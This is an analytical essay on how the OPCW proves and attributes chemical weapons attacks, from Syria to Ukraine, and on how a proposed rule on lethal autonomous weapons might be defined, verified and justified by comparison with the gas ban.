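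## How a violation is proved and who gets named

An inspector can check a pesticide plant against its declaration in a day. After a suspected gas attack, investigators have to establish whether somebody used a chemical as a weapon, and then who did it. In several countries, governments have let the OPCW determine whether a chemical weapon was used, but they have authorised it to name the attacker only in Syria.

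### Samples, wreckage and witnesses

Sarin evaporates quickly, but it leaves breakdown products in the soil and binds to proteins in the blood, where laboratories can detect it for weeks. Investigators therefore have separate chances to find evidence of it in soil, bomb fragments and blood from the same attack. Chlorine is much harder to prove because the gas disperses within hours and leaves mostly chloride, which is also in table salt.

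A sample is weak evidence without a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held it since its collection, backed by sealed containers and a signature at each handover. If the record has a gap, an accused government can argue that somebody added the poison later. OPCW inspectors prefer to collect samples themselves, but many attacks happen in places they cannot safely reach. After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the OPCW (2017) decided not to send a team into the town. Its investigators instead attended autopsies in a neighbouring country and watched doctors take the specimens.

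The OPCW then divides each sample between at least two designated laboratories, national laboratories that have passed its regular tests. It also sends control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling the chemists which is which. A laboratory that finds nerve agent in a clean control has probably contaminated its equipment.

Chemical analysis shows what the victims breathed but not how it reached them. To work out how, investigators measure craters, study munition remains, and interview victims, doctors and "spotters", local people who watched for aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn others. Some governments supply flight data. No single source has to be conclusive if several agree and are unlikely to share the same error.

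### The impurity in Syria's sarin

Syrian sarin formed when two components mixed inside the bomb on its way to the target. One was the compound DF, and the other was isopropyl alcohol with hexamine, which absorbs the acid the reaction produces. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* describes this recipe, which chemists identified in the Khan Shaykhun samples.

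The DF also contained an impurity, which the OPCW regards as a "marker chemical" for DF from Syrian laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. Investigators later found a strong match between a munition from an attack on the town of Ltamenah on 30 March 2017 and DF from Syria's stockpile.

Chemists could match the impurity only because Syria had given up its declared stockpile in 2014, which gave the OPCW reference material. If a government had declared nothing, chemists would have had an unusual impurity and nothing to match it to.

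A match shows where the ingredients came from but doesn't identify who used them, because rebels could in theory have stolen some. The evidence about delivery rules out the rebels at Ltamenah. The investigators concluded that a Syrian Su-22 jet from Shayrat airbase had dropped the bomb, as al-bab (2020) reports, and the rebels had no aircraft.

### Three bodies and their powers

The OPCW set up its Fact-Finding Mission for Syria in 2014. It decides only whether someone used a chemical as a weapon. A joint mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, which the Security Council created in 2015, could also say who did it. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists six attacks that the mechanism attributed, four to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State. The Trench notes that the mechanism said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack. The mechanism's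 head presented that finding to the Security Council on 7 November 2017, and Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal later that month.

No state has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. It investigates cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the joint mechanism reached no conclusion.

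The Team cannot compel anyone to give evidence, convict an individual or formally rule that a state has broken the convention. It establishes facts and passes its reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN secretary-general. Its evidence goes to a separate UN body that prepares case files on Syria for prosecutors.

The Team uses the same standard of proof as commissions of inquiry, "reasonable grounds", which means that a sufficient and reliable body of information supports the conclusion. This is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt a criminal court requires, and no defence lawyer has cross-examined the witnesses.

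| Team's report | Attack | Agent | Whom the Team held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force jets |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah hospital, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter |
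| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force helicopter |

Together the joint mechanism and the Team have named the attacker in 13 cases, and in ten of them it was the Syrian government. The Syrian Network for Human Rights has documented 222 chemical attacks, so most reported attacks still have no officially named attacker.

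Syria's former government called the Saraqib report "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The United Nations (2020) circulated a protest that Western countries had imposed the Team in breach of the convention and its principle of consensus. The procedural complaint is weak because the convention allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. But the accused and its allies can easily dismiss a body set up over their objections, so its reports need physical evidence that others can check.

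### The Kafr Zeita cylinder

On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder hit the top of a rebel-held cave system near the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita, about 300 metres from an underground hospital. The cylinder broke open, tumbled to the valley floor and released gas that injured at least 35 people, none fatally. The OPCW (2026) published the Team's report on the attack more than nine years later.

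The Fact-Finding Mission received the cylinder in April 2017, six months after the attack, so its chain of custody began late. To link it to the attack, investigators authenticated photographs and videos from the following morning, and a munitions specialist confirmed that they showed the same cylinder. In early 2022 the OPCW (2022) announced the mission's conclusion that someone had used the cylinder as a weapon. The Team took up the case in March 2024 and worked on it for less than two of the nine years.

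The Team's chemists took 12 new samples from the cylinder in October 2024. If chlorine had escaped from the broken top, its traces should be strongest there. Corrosion at the neck contained about seven times as much chloride as corrosion on the body. It also commissioned research that identified a compound that forms when reactive chlorine attacks this kind of paint. The paint near the neck had 21 times as much of this compound as the paint farther down.

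Bleach could have produced the paint compound too, so the chemists examined what remained of the brass valve. Chlorine gas strips zinc from the surface of brass and leaves red copper. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show a red-brown valve. In a laboratory test, chlorine turned similar brass that colour within 30 minutes, while bleach turned it black-green.

The colour also counts against the theory that rebels brought in a cylinder from an earlier attack. On a cylinder from Saraqib, corrosion had covered the red surface within 14 days, and the Team knew of no other nearby chlorine attack recent enough to supply a valve still that red. The cylinder also had a cradle and three fins, a design that investigators had never seen before but that became standard in later Syrian attacks, so anyone faking the attack would have had to guess what the government would use next.

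Computer modelling of the dents suggested that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second. The valley is at most 30 metres deep, and an object dropped from that height lands at about 24 metres per second, so nobody could have pushed the cylinder off the edge. An expert simulated more than 40,000 drops, and the results were consistent with a drop from a helicopter above 550 metres or from a plane flying unusually slowly below 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

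To find the helicopter's base, the Team began with 13 airfields within range:

- Rebels held six, and they had no crewed aircraft.
- One was too close to the front line for such a mission.
- Satellite images showed the right type of helicopter, the Mi-8/17, at only four of the other six.
- At least five spotters pointed to one of those four, Hama.

The last steps are the weakest. Syria's new authorities gave the Team flight records from Hama for that day, which list no matching flight. Experts advised that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of them. That is plausible, but it means the records could not have counted against the Team's conclusion. Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria, and the Team ruled out a Russian one mainly because it had no information suggesting that one was involved. The Team also received recordings of the supposed pilot's radio traffic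 but could not authenticate them.

Witnesses can also be wrong about details. At least 14 described a yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the sun set at 18:16 and the attack took place between 19:00 and 19:40.

The evidence that a chlorine cylinder fell from a helicopter is very strong. The evidence that the helicopter was Syrian is also strong, mainly because the later attacks used the same design. The Team concluded that the helicopter had flown for the Tiger Forces, an elite unit, but could not establish who gave the order. In March the Team added a caution to the table of markings on the cylinder, which include a Chinese brand name. The OPCW (2026) noted that industrial cylinders have many uses.

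### Ukraine and Salisbury

On 28 February 2025 a drone attacked a Ukrainian border guard post near the village of Mariivka. Ukrainian investigators collected two grenade shells, soil, plants and the remains of a drone, and the OPCW sent a team at Ukraine's request. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), the team verified the chain of custody. Two laboratories, working separately, found the tear gas CS in the grenades and the soil, and a faint trace of it on the drone's frame.

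The physical evidence is better than at Kafr Zeita, where the OPCW waited six months for the cylinder. But the OPCW has not said who sent the drone. Its staff cannot open an investigation on their own initiative, and the 2018 decision requires them to identify perpetrators only in Syria. For other countries, the decision endorses the idea in principle and offers technical help on request. In July 2025 Ukraine asked for an independent body that could name the attackers, and the OPCW's staff referred the request to the other member states, which could create such a body by another vote.

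Ukraine itself has since blamed Russian troops, in a 79-page report on a CS attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. The OPCW circulated the report in November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards. Russia's envoy claimed that the case rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

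A sound chain of custody shows that nobody tampered with the grenade, but it doesn't show which army dropped it. A Russian-made grenade is only modest evidence of Russian use, since armies capture each other's weapons. Ukrainian prosecutors have also named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 such cases, the news agency UNN reports. Even at one case a day, investigating them all would take more than 38 years.

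In Salisbury, too, the OPCW identified the poison and left the accusation to governments. Its laboratories confirmed in April 2018 that Britain had correctly identified the nerve agent, and they found it very pure. The purity made the agent harder to trace, because the Syrian match had depended on an impurity. Russia had never declared any Novichok, so the OPCW had no Russian stock to compare it with. British police identified suspects from security cameras, travel records and traces of the agent in a London hotel room.

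### Consequences for those named

After the Team's first report, the OPCW's members called on Syria to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Syria did not comply, and the members suspended its voting rights, so the Team's finding did lead to a penalty for the state.

Individuals have faced much less accountability. The public version of the Kafr Zeita report blacks out the name of every officer it mentions, and even that of Bashar al-Assad, the president who fled in December 2024. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in November 2023 over the Ghouta attack. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was still head of state when it was issued, and the judges then issued another. Assad lives in Russia, which is unlikely to hand him over. As of July 2025, Syria had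 not passed the criminal legislation that the CWC requires.

### The drone in Libya

A chemical attack leaves traces that a laboratory can test, but a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wounds and fragments as one that a pilot steered. In the best-known accusation so far, the wreckage did little to settle whether the drone had chosen its own target.

In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their convoys. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, among the weapons and called it a lethal autonomous weapon. It described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

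News outlets around the world reported this as perhaps the first time a machine had autonomously killed people, but the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or show that the drones had operated in an autonomous mode during the attacks. The phrase "remotely engaged" could even suggest that someone was controlling them. The head of the manufacturer, STM, said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button, but the company had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities and had an obvious interest in denying the story.

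The panel's job was to monitor an arms embargo, and photographs of a wrecked Kargu-2 were good evidence for that purpose because they showed that somebody had brought the drone into Libya. They could not show what the software was doing when the drone crashed. The report therefore supports the claim that a drone advertised as autonomous was in the war, but not that it chose a target there.

### What could count as proof

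Investigators could reason by elimination, as the Team did at Kafr Zeita. If a drone had destroyed a moving truck, for example, they would need separate evidence against each explanation other than software choosing the target.

| Explanation | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| A pilot steered by radio | Recordings that show no signal to or from the drone |
| A pilot steered through a fibre-optic cable | No cable on the ground and no spool in the wreck |
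| A pilot steered by satellite | No satellite terminal in the wreck |
| A pilot marked the truck and software finished the attack | The link ended before the truck came into the camera's view |
| The crew entered coordinates before launch | The truck was elsewhere at launch |

If investigators could rule out all five, software must have picked the truck. In practice the fourth would be the hardest to rule out. Terminal guidance is standard on Ukrainian drones, so radio silence in the last few hundred metres doesn't show that software chose the target. Investigators would also need the army under attack to have recorded the radio signals, and the army's own jamming might have drowned them out.

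A drone that crashes without exploding is more useful as evidence than one that explodes. If the maker has not encrypted its memory, engineers could read it and learn whether the software has an autonomous mode, and a log might show whether that mode was on. Soldiers could testify about their orders, and a video might show one operator launching more drones than one person could steer.

Proving that a weapon was autonomous would still not prove a crime. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so under present law investigators would have to show that the attack broke a rule that also binds human pilots, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. How the target was chosen would determine whether there was a violation only if states adopted a rule that depends on it.

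### Sealed engagement records

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that armies should keep the missing evidence themselves. When an operator approved a strike, the control station would save a file recording what was on the screen, the command, the time and the identity of the person responsible. The army would send a cryptographic hash of the file to the treaty's organisation and keep the file itself secret.

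If another state later complains about the strike, the army opens that one file to investigators, who compute the hash again. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the army sealed it. The army does not have to reveal its other strikes or its targeting code, which removes much of the conflict between openness and security that hampers inspection. The organisation would need to store little data. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, so 10,000 strikes a day would produce 320 kilobytes, less than many phone photographs.

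The records could also reveal when approval was only a formality, because their timestamps would show how long an operator spent on each target.

But a hash proves only that a file has not changed since it was sealed, and the file could have been false from the start. An army could have a program send the approval and record it under an officer's name. It could also seal no records for its secret missions. The flight records from Hama listed no flight that matched the Kafr Zeita attack, and a government willing to omit a helicopter flight could do the same with drone flights.

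A treaty could presume guilt whenever a state fails to produce the record of a strike that investigators have traced to its drones. That would give armies a strong reason to keep records, but innocent armies would lose some when enemies destroyed their control stations. At 10,000 strikes a day, losing 1% of records would leave 100 strikes a day that the army could not prove lawful. An enemy could also launch captured drones and demand records that the accused state never had.

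The accused state therefore controls the best evidence. Syria's former government refused to let the Team into the country, but the Team still had a cylinder, medical records and witnesses. If a state refused to share its engagement records, investigators would usually have only the wreck of a drone that a pilot could have flown.

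## Where each ban draws its line

The investigators at Kafr Zeita had a great deal to prove, but nobody doubted that dropping chlorine on people from a helicopter would break the rule. Governments have no such shared idea of what would count as a violation for autonomous weapons. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a sharp line also helps armies hold back in the first place, and gas was one of his main examples.

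### "Some gas" and "no gas"

Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. In an earlier book, he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Other places would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of that one.

Armies at war have a similar problem. Both sides may want a limit on gas, but they can hardly negotiate one, so each has to guess which limit the other will recognise. Schelling listed several that might have made sense, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Each leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances, and an army that has just been gassed cannot tell which limit its enemy has in mind. "No gas" is, in Schelling's words, "simple and unambiguous".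 He thought that if the two sides failed to find a limit at the first attempt, they might lose the chance of having any.

City bombing shows what happens without such a line. In 1939 the main governments said they would attack only military targets, but factories and railway yards were in cities, and bomber crews often missed. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake, and British bombers attacked Berlin the next night. Legro's explanation, that air forces wanted to bomb and armies did not want to use gas, also fits these events. The two accounts are compatible, because an organisation that already wants to use a weapon can most easily exploit a vague limit.

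For a line like this to work, both sides must draw it in the same place, and both must notice when someone crosses it. A rule on autonomous weapons could meet only one of these conditions.

### How the CWC defines a poison

"No gas" works as a rule about fighting but cannot work as a rule about what a country may own, because the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical includes chlorine, most pesticides and many medicines. The definition covers any chemical whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm.

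The general purpose criterion solves this by listing the purposes for which people may have toxic chemicals:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the purpose. An army laboratory may hold ten grams of sarin for testing masks but not ten tonnes, even if it states the same purpose.

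It is hard to judge what a toxic chemical is for in a factory but easy on a battlefield, because none of the purposes the CWC permits covers spraying it at enemy troops. The treaty's rule on possession can therefore be complicated while its rule for soldiers stays close to "no gas".

Chlorine is a hard case for this arrangement. The 2013 disarmament deal could remove Syria's sarin, but removing its chlorine would have harmed its water supply. Still, dropping a cylinder of chlorine on a town from a helicopter clearly has no peaceful purpose. Everyday chemicals make it much harder to carry out inspections and prove violations, but they hardly make it less clear what the ban prohibits.

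### Tear gas

The line has been least clear for irritants. The English text of the 1925 Geneva Protocol bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", while the French text has "similaires" (similar) where the English has "other". A lawyer could argue from the French that tear gas is not similar enough to asphyxiating or poisonous gases to be banned. Britain said in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas. In 1970, after its forces had begun using CS in Northern Ireland, it said that CS was less harmful than the tear gases of 1930 and so fell outside the Protocol.

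In Vietnam the United States tried a policy of "some gas". In March 1965 the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said that the United States was not embarking on gas warfare and expected to use irritants only in riots or similar situations. Within about a year American units were using the tear gas CS to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels, sometimes just before bombing them. The limit Rusk described did not last, as Schelling's argument would predict. But the Americans never moved on to lethal gas, so breaching the limit did not end all restraint, as it did in Ethiopia, where Italian aircraft went from tear gas to mustard within a month.

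Article I of the CWC covers irritants in a separate paragraph, in which each state agrees not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Governments only have to declare which agents they hold for riot control. The separate paragraph let governments that regarded tear gas as a chemical weapon sign the same text as governments that did not. The drawback is that the treaty never defines "method of warfare".

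The United States reads the phrase narrowly. President Ford's executive order on exceptions to the American renunciation of 1975 allows irritants in "defensive military modes to save lives", such as controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrew, and dealing with attackers who use civilians as a screen. When the Senate approved the CWC in 1997, it required the president to leave that order in place. So if a helicopter crew dropped CS around a crashed pilot to hold off a hostile crowd, the United States could call it lawful, while some of its allies would probably call it a violation.

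This ambiguity does little to help Russia in Ukraine. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of dropping CS into trenches to force soldiers into the open, which is a method of warfare on any reading of the ban. Chloropicrin is a scheduled chemical, so it is not legally a riot control agent. If irritants are eroding the norm there, the familiarity of tear gas is a likelier cause than the ban's wording.

A blanket ban in war also has a practical justification. Soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot test it, so they may assume it is lethal and retaliate with lethal gas.

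After the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, governments disagreed about whether the CWC's exception for law enforcement allowed police to use knockout gas. The members took 19 years to settle the question. In December 2021 they voted 85 to 10, with Russia among those opposed, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

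### What the Geneva text counts as autonomous

The expert group's final text of 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The Geneva text uses the word "capable", so it classifies a weapon only by what it could do. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair said that the description does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to use those tests but had not adopted them. Under the CWC, by contrast, whether a chemical is banned depends on why someone has it, so most chlorine falls outside the ban.

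The choice closes a loophole, since an army could otherwise call a drone that hunts soldiers an anti-tank weapon with a secondary function. But it also makes the category very large. The CWC can ban everything it defines as a chemical weapon because its definition already excludes chemicals intended for legitimate purposes. The Geneva text excludes very little, so banning everything in its definition would also ban weapons that nobody objects to.

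It is also unclear which components the definition covers. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. The final wording, from September, refers only to components that operate together, which the chair considered equivalent. The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that the two are equivalent in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The old wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. Under the final wording, a sensor or an analysis program in a network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because its output could feed into an attack. SIPRI had found that an earlier draft would not cover AI that only advises on targets. The final wording may cover some of that software if it passes targets to a weapon with no operator in between.

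Governments could have chosen the much narrower definition that China proposed in 2018. Among other things, it requires that the device learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. No existing weapon fits it, according to the University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems*, and none is likely to soon. A ban on that category would be as clear as "no gas", but it would protect nobody because armies would have no such weapons to give up.

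### Prohibited and regulated weapons

Because the definition is so broad, the text sorts weapons into two tiers, prohibiting some and regulating the rest. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibits systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that armies cannot use in line with the law of war for some other reason. It also prohibits using a system when the attacker cannot anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires.

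The law of war already forbids all of this for every weapon. The prohibited tier therefore applies existing rules to a new kind of weapon and names no weapon an army would have to give up. Each government decides for itself whether its drone can comply, much as a government in Schelling's example would decide how much gas was acceptable.

The same draft said that states should not make, buy, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot comply, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Some observers criticized that exception in January. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair said it came from the cluster munitions treaty, and that a participant replied that the draft had left out that treaty's reporting duties. The CWC has a similar exception for protective research, backed by declarations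 and inspections.

In September the chair deleted the disputed paragraph, explaining that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria's delegate regretted losing the language on manufacturing, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Without that paragraph, the text mostly concerns use, like the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

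For regulated weapons the central requirement is human control. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it listed ways to provide it:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal questions
- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- no significant change to the mission's parameters without a human
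- a way to switch the weapon off, or a mechanism that makes it disable itself

By September delegates were using a new word order, "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group that week, had urged states to apply "human" to both. Otherwise an army could argue that software may do the controlling as long as a person exercised judgement at some earlier stage. Türkiye came close to this position when it stated for the record that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised.

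Most of these requirements are matters of degree. A limit on how long a drone may operate is sensible, but it could be one hour or one week, and an enemy watching the drone circle overhead cannot tell which limit its crew has set.

### Four weapons

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would regulate the rest. On 3 December, two weeks after the Geneva conference ended, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on weapons that target people.

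Realistic cases show where these proposals differ. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, catalogues scenarios for this kind of exercise in its *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026). The table applies the proposals to four simple cases and includes, for comparison, a ban on every weapon that chooses its own targets.

| Weapon | Total ban | Geneva text | ICRC proposal |
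|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic gun | Banned | Allowed, with limits | Allowed, with limits |
| Anti-personnel mine | Probably banned | Unclear | Banned |
| Drone that homes in on a target an operator picked | Allowed | Outside the definition | Allowed |
| Swarm sent to find soldiers | Banned | Allowed if the army can keep to the law of war | Banned |

**The ship's gun.** A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the roughly 1.5-kilometre effective range of a gun like the Phalanx in five seconds. European Security & Defence's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2024) treats autonomy against missiles as already accepted because people react too slowly. The gun meets the Geneva definition because it can hit crewed aircraft as well as missiles. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. The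 ICRC would allow the gun because its software looks for fast-moving objects rather than people. Of the proposals in the table, only a total ban would prohibit the gun, and navies would never agree to that.

Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts mines among existing autonomous weapons. A mine attacks without an operator, but a pressure plate can hardly be said to identify or select anyone. The American directive avoids the question by excluding mines, and the Geneva draft left room to exclude types of system later. An anti-personnel mine meets the ICRC's test because a person's presence sets it off. The 1997 landmine treaty defines these mines in nearly the same way, so the ICRC is extending a line that most governments have already accepted. However, the recent European withdrawals from that treaty show that governments may abandon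 the line when they feel threatened by a neighbour.

The ICRC's line is harder to apply to an anti-vehicle mine. An object triggers the mine, but a simple fuse cannot distinguish a tank from a bus, and the ICRC would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature. The Geneva list of controls would favour mines that switch themselves off. Members of the CCW already have a precise rule of this kind for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and after 120 days no more than one in a thousand may still work.

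None of the proposals would ban a homing drone whose target a person has chosen. The chair's recorded understanding extends this to a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that personnel have identified. A drone that picks one truck from a column an officer has marked would therefore stay outside the definition. It is less clear whether it would if it arrived twenty minutes later and the column had mixed with civilian traffic. Still, armies could keep terminal guidance under any of these rules, provided that the drone cannot also choose targets for itself.

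An officer sends a swarm of 30 small drones into a wood with orders to attack any soldier they find in the next hour. The officer has chosen the class of target, and the drones select the individuals. The chair's statement places such a system inside the Geneva definition. It would be unlawful only if the attacker could not distinguish soldiers from civilians or limit the effects, and an army would answer that the wood had no civilians in it and that the drones had a boundary, a time limit and an off switch. The December draft also advised restricting these weapons to "military objects". Taken literally, that leaves out soldiers, but delegates evidently did not read it that way, since campaigners are still asking for a ban on targeting people. The ICRC would ban the swarm however carefully the officer planned the attack.

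### The closest equivalent to "no gas"

A total ban on autonomous weapons has the same form as "no gas", but armies crossed that line more than forty years ago, and they have good reasons not to go back. A ban on unpredictable weapons would lack such a clear line, because every weapon is unpredictable to some extent. Governments would have to agree how much is too much, as they would under a rule that allowed "some gas".

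A rule against autonomous weapons that select people as targets comes closest to the clear line of the chemical weapons ban. A soldier can remember it, and an officer can tell whether an order breaks it without calculating a probability. The Pentagon's 2012 directive already used this distinction. It let crews use supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships and bases without a special review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Weapons that selected people needed approval from senior officials. This was far from a ban, but it shows that a major military found the distinction workable.

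Critics can fairly call the line arbitrary, because it would let software kill four people inside a tank but not the soldier walking beside it. Schelling argued that an arbitrary limit can hold if it is conspicuous. Armies have stopped at rivers and lines of latitude that had no moral importance, because both sides could recognize them.

Evasion is a more serious problem. An army could train its drones to recognise rifles or motorcycles and say that it attacks only objects, much as releasing chlorine from cylinders evaded a law that mentioned projectiles. A rule modelled on the general purpose criterion could ban any target profile that an army uses to attack people, whatever object the software looks for. Inspectors would then have to judge purpose, but battlefield casualties would help them do so.

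The line for autonomous weapons meets Schelling's other condition, that the enemy must notice a violation, much less well. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine already face drones that chase individual men, and they cannot tell from the ground whether a pilot is steering.

The ban would restrict some forces much more than others. Navies and air forces would lose little, since they mostly attack ships, aircraft, vehicles and launchers. Armies fighting infantry would lose more. If an operator had to choose each of the swarm's 30 targets and took 20 seconds over each, the attack would occupy that person for ten minutes, and the radio or cable link would have to survive until every drone had a target. Jamming would break many of those links. An army could still guard a perimeter with guns that detect intruders automatically, but a soldier would have to decide whether to fire.

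Armies that are short of soldiers and face massed infantry under heavy jamming would therefore lose the most under the rule. Today that describes Ukraine's army above all. A government expecting a war at sea would lose little by accepting the rule. By 1939 most generals considered gas a nuisance they could do without, but few commanders on the front in Ukraine would say that about a drone that finds infantry without a radio link.

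## Whether autonomous killing repels people as poison does

Commanders in Ukraine value self-guided drones much more than most generals valued gas in 1939, so a rule against the drones would need more help from public disgust than the gas ban did. Gas casualties provoked plenty of disgust, because blisters, blindness and fluid in the lungs were easy to describe and photograph. An autonomous drone kills with an ordinary explosive and causes the same wounds as a piloted one. Critics object to how it chooses its target, which a photograph can't show.

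A taboo on autonomous weapons could still form. In Price's genealogy, rulers condemned poison more because they could not defend themselves against it than because of its effects on the body. People can therefore come to despise a weapon for the way it kills. But the aversion to poison developed over centuries before anyone made gas shells.

### Dignity or civilian deaths

Sharkey (2018) sorts the objections to autonomous weapons into doubts that they can obey the law of war, the belief that killing requires human judgement, and fears about global stability. Campaigners usually express the legal doubts as a warning about civilian deaths and the belief in human judgement as an argument about dignity.

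The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded partly by stressing that these weapons harm civilians as readily as soldiers. Many supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have copied them, arguing that the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians and are therefore unlawful. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, think this is risky because engineers can improve recognition software, which a mine's pressure plate does not have, and the objection disappears once the software is good enough. They want campaigners to put human dignity first, because better software does not answer that objection.

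The dignity argument starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a thing. A soldier who fires at an enemy can recognise a human being and hold back. Software compares sensor readings with a stored profile, without understanding what a life is worth. The person it kills dies for matching a description, even if the attack was lawful and hit the intended person. In a passage that the ICRC (2018) reprinted on its blog, Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn wrote that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill a human is "to abandon the concept of human dignity". Kahn (2022) examines a similar statement by Peter Asaro, who concluded that states should prohibit the weapons. Human Rights Watch makes the argument in terms of human rights, all of which it says rest on dignity.

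But it is hard to say exactly what the principle forbids. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates and never sees the people it kills. If those deaths respect the victims' dignity, it is unclear why deaths from an autonomous drone would not, and if they don't, the same objection applies to much of modern war. A defender can answer that an officer chose to shell that particular trench, whereas nobody chose the particular man a drone found in a wood. The difference is real but small, because an officer did choose to send the drone into the wood to attack soldiers.

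Requiring people to make the decision to kill, for the sake of dignity, would also lead to more mistaken strikes if software makes fewer mistakes than people. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?* lists reasons why it might. A machine does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It can also carry more sensors than a soldier, and it feels no fear or anger. If pilots hit the wrong target in 10 strikes out of 100 and software did so in 5, insisting on pilots would mean 50 more mistaken strikes in every thousand.

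In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor O'Connell rejects this kind of bargaining, arguing that legal principles based on fundamental moral ones are not open to reinterpretation whenever they slow a weapons race. Her position is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to accept extra deaths if following those principles leads to them.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka call an objection contingent if better technology could remove it. A taboo that rested on contingent objections would weaken as the software improved, so it matters whether the public's objections are contingent.

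### What people tell pollsters

Public opinion has a small formal role in the law of war. The Martens Clause, which diplomats first adopted at The Hague in 1899 and repeated in a 1977 treaty, appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Campaigners therefore cite polls as legal evidence as well as political support.

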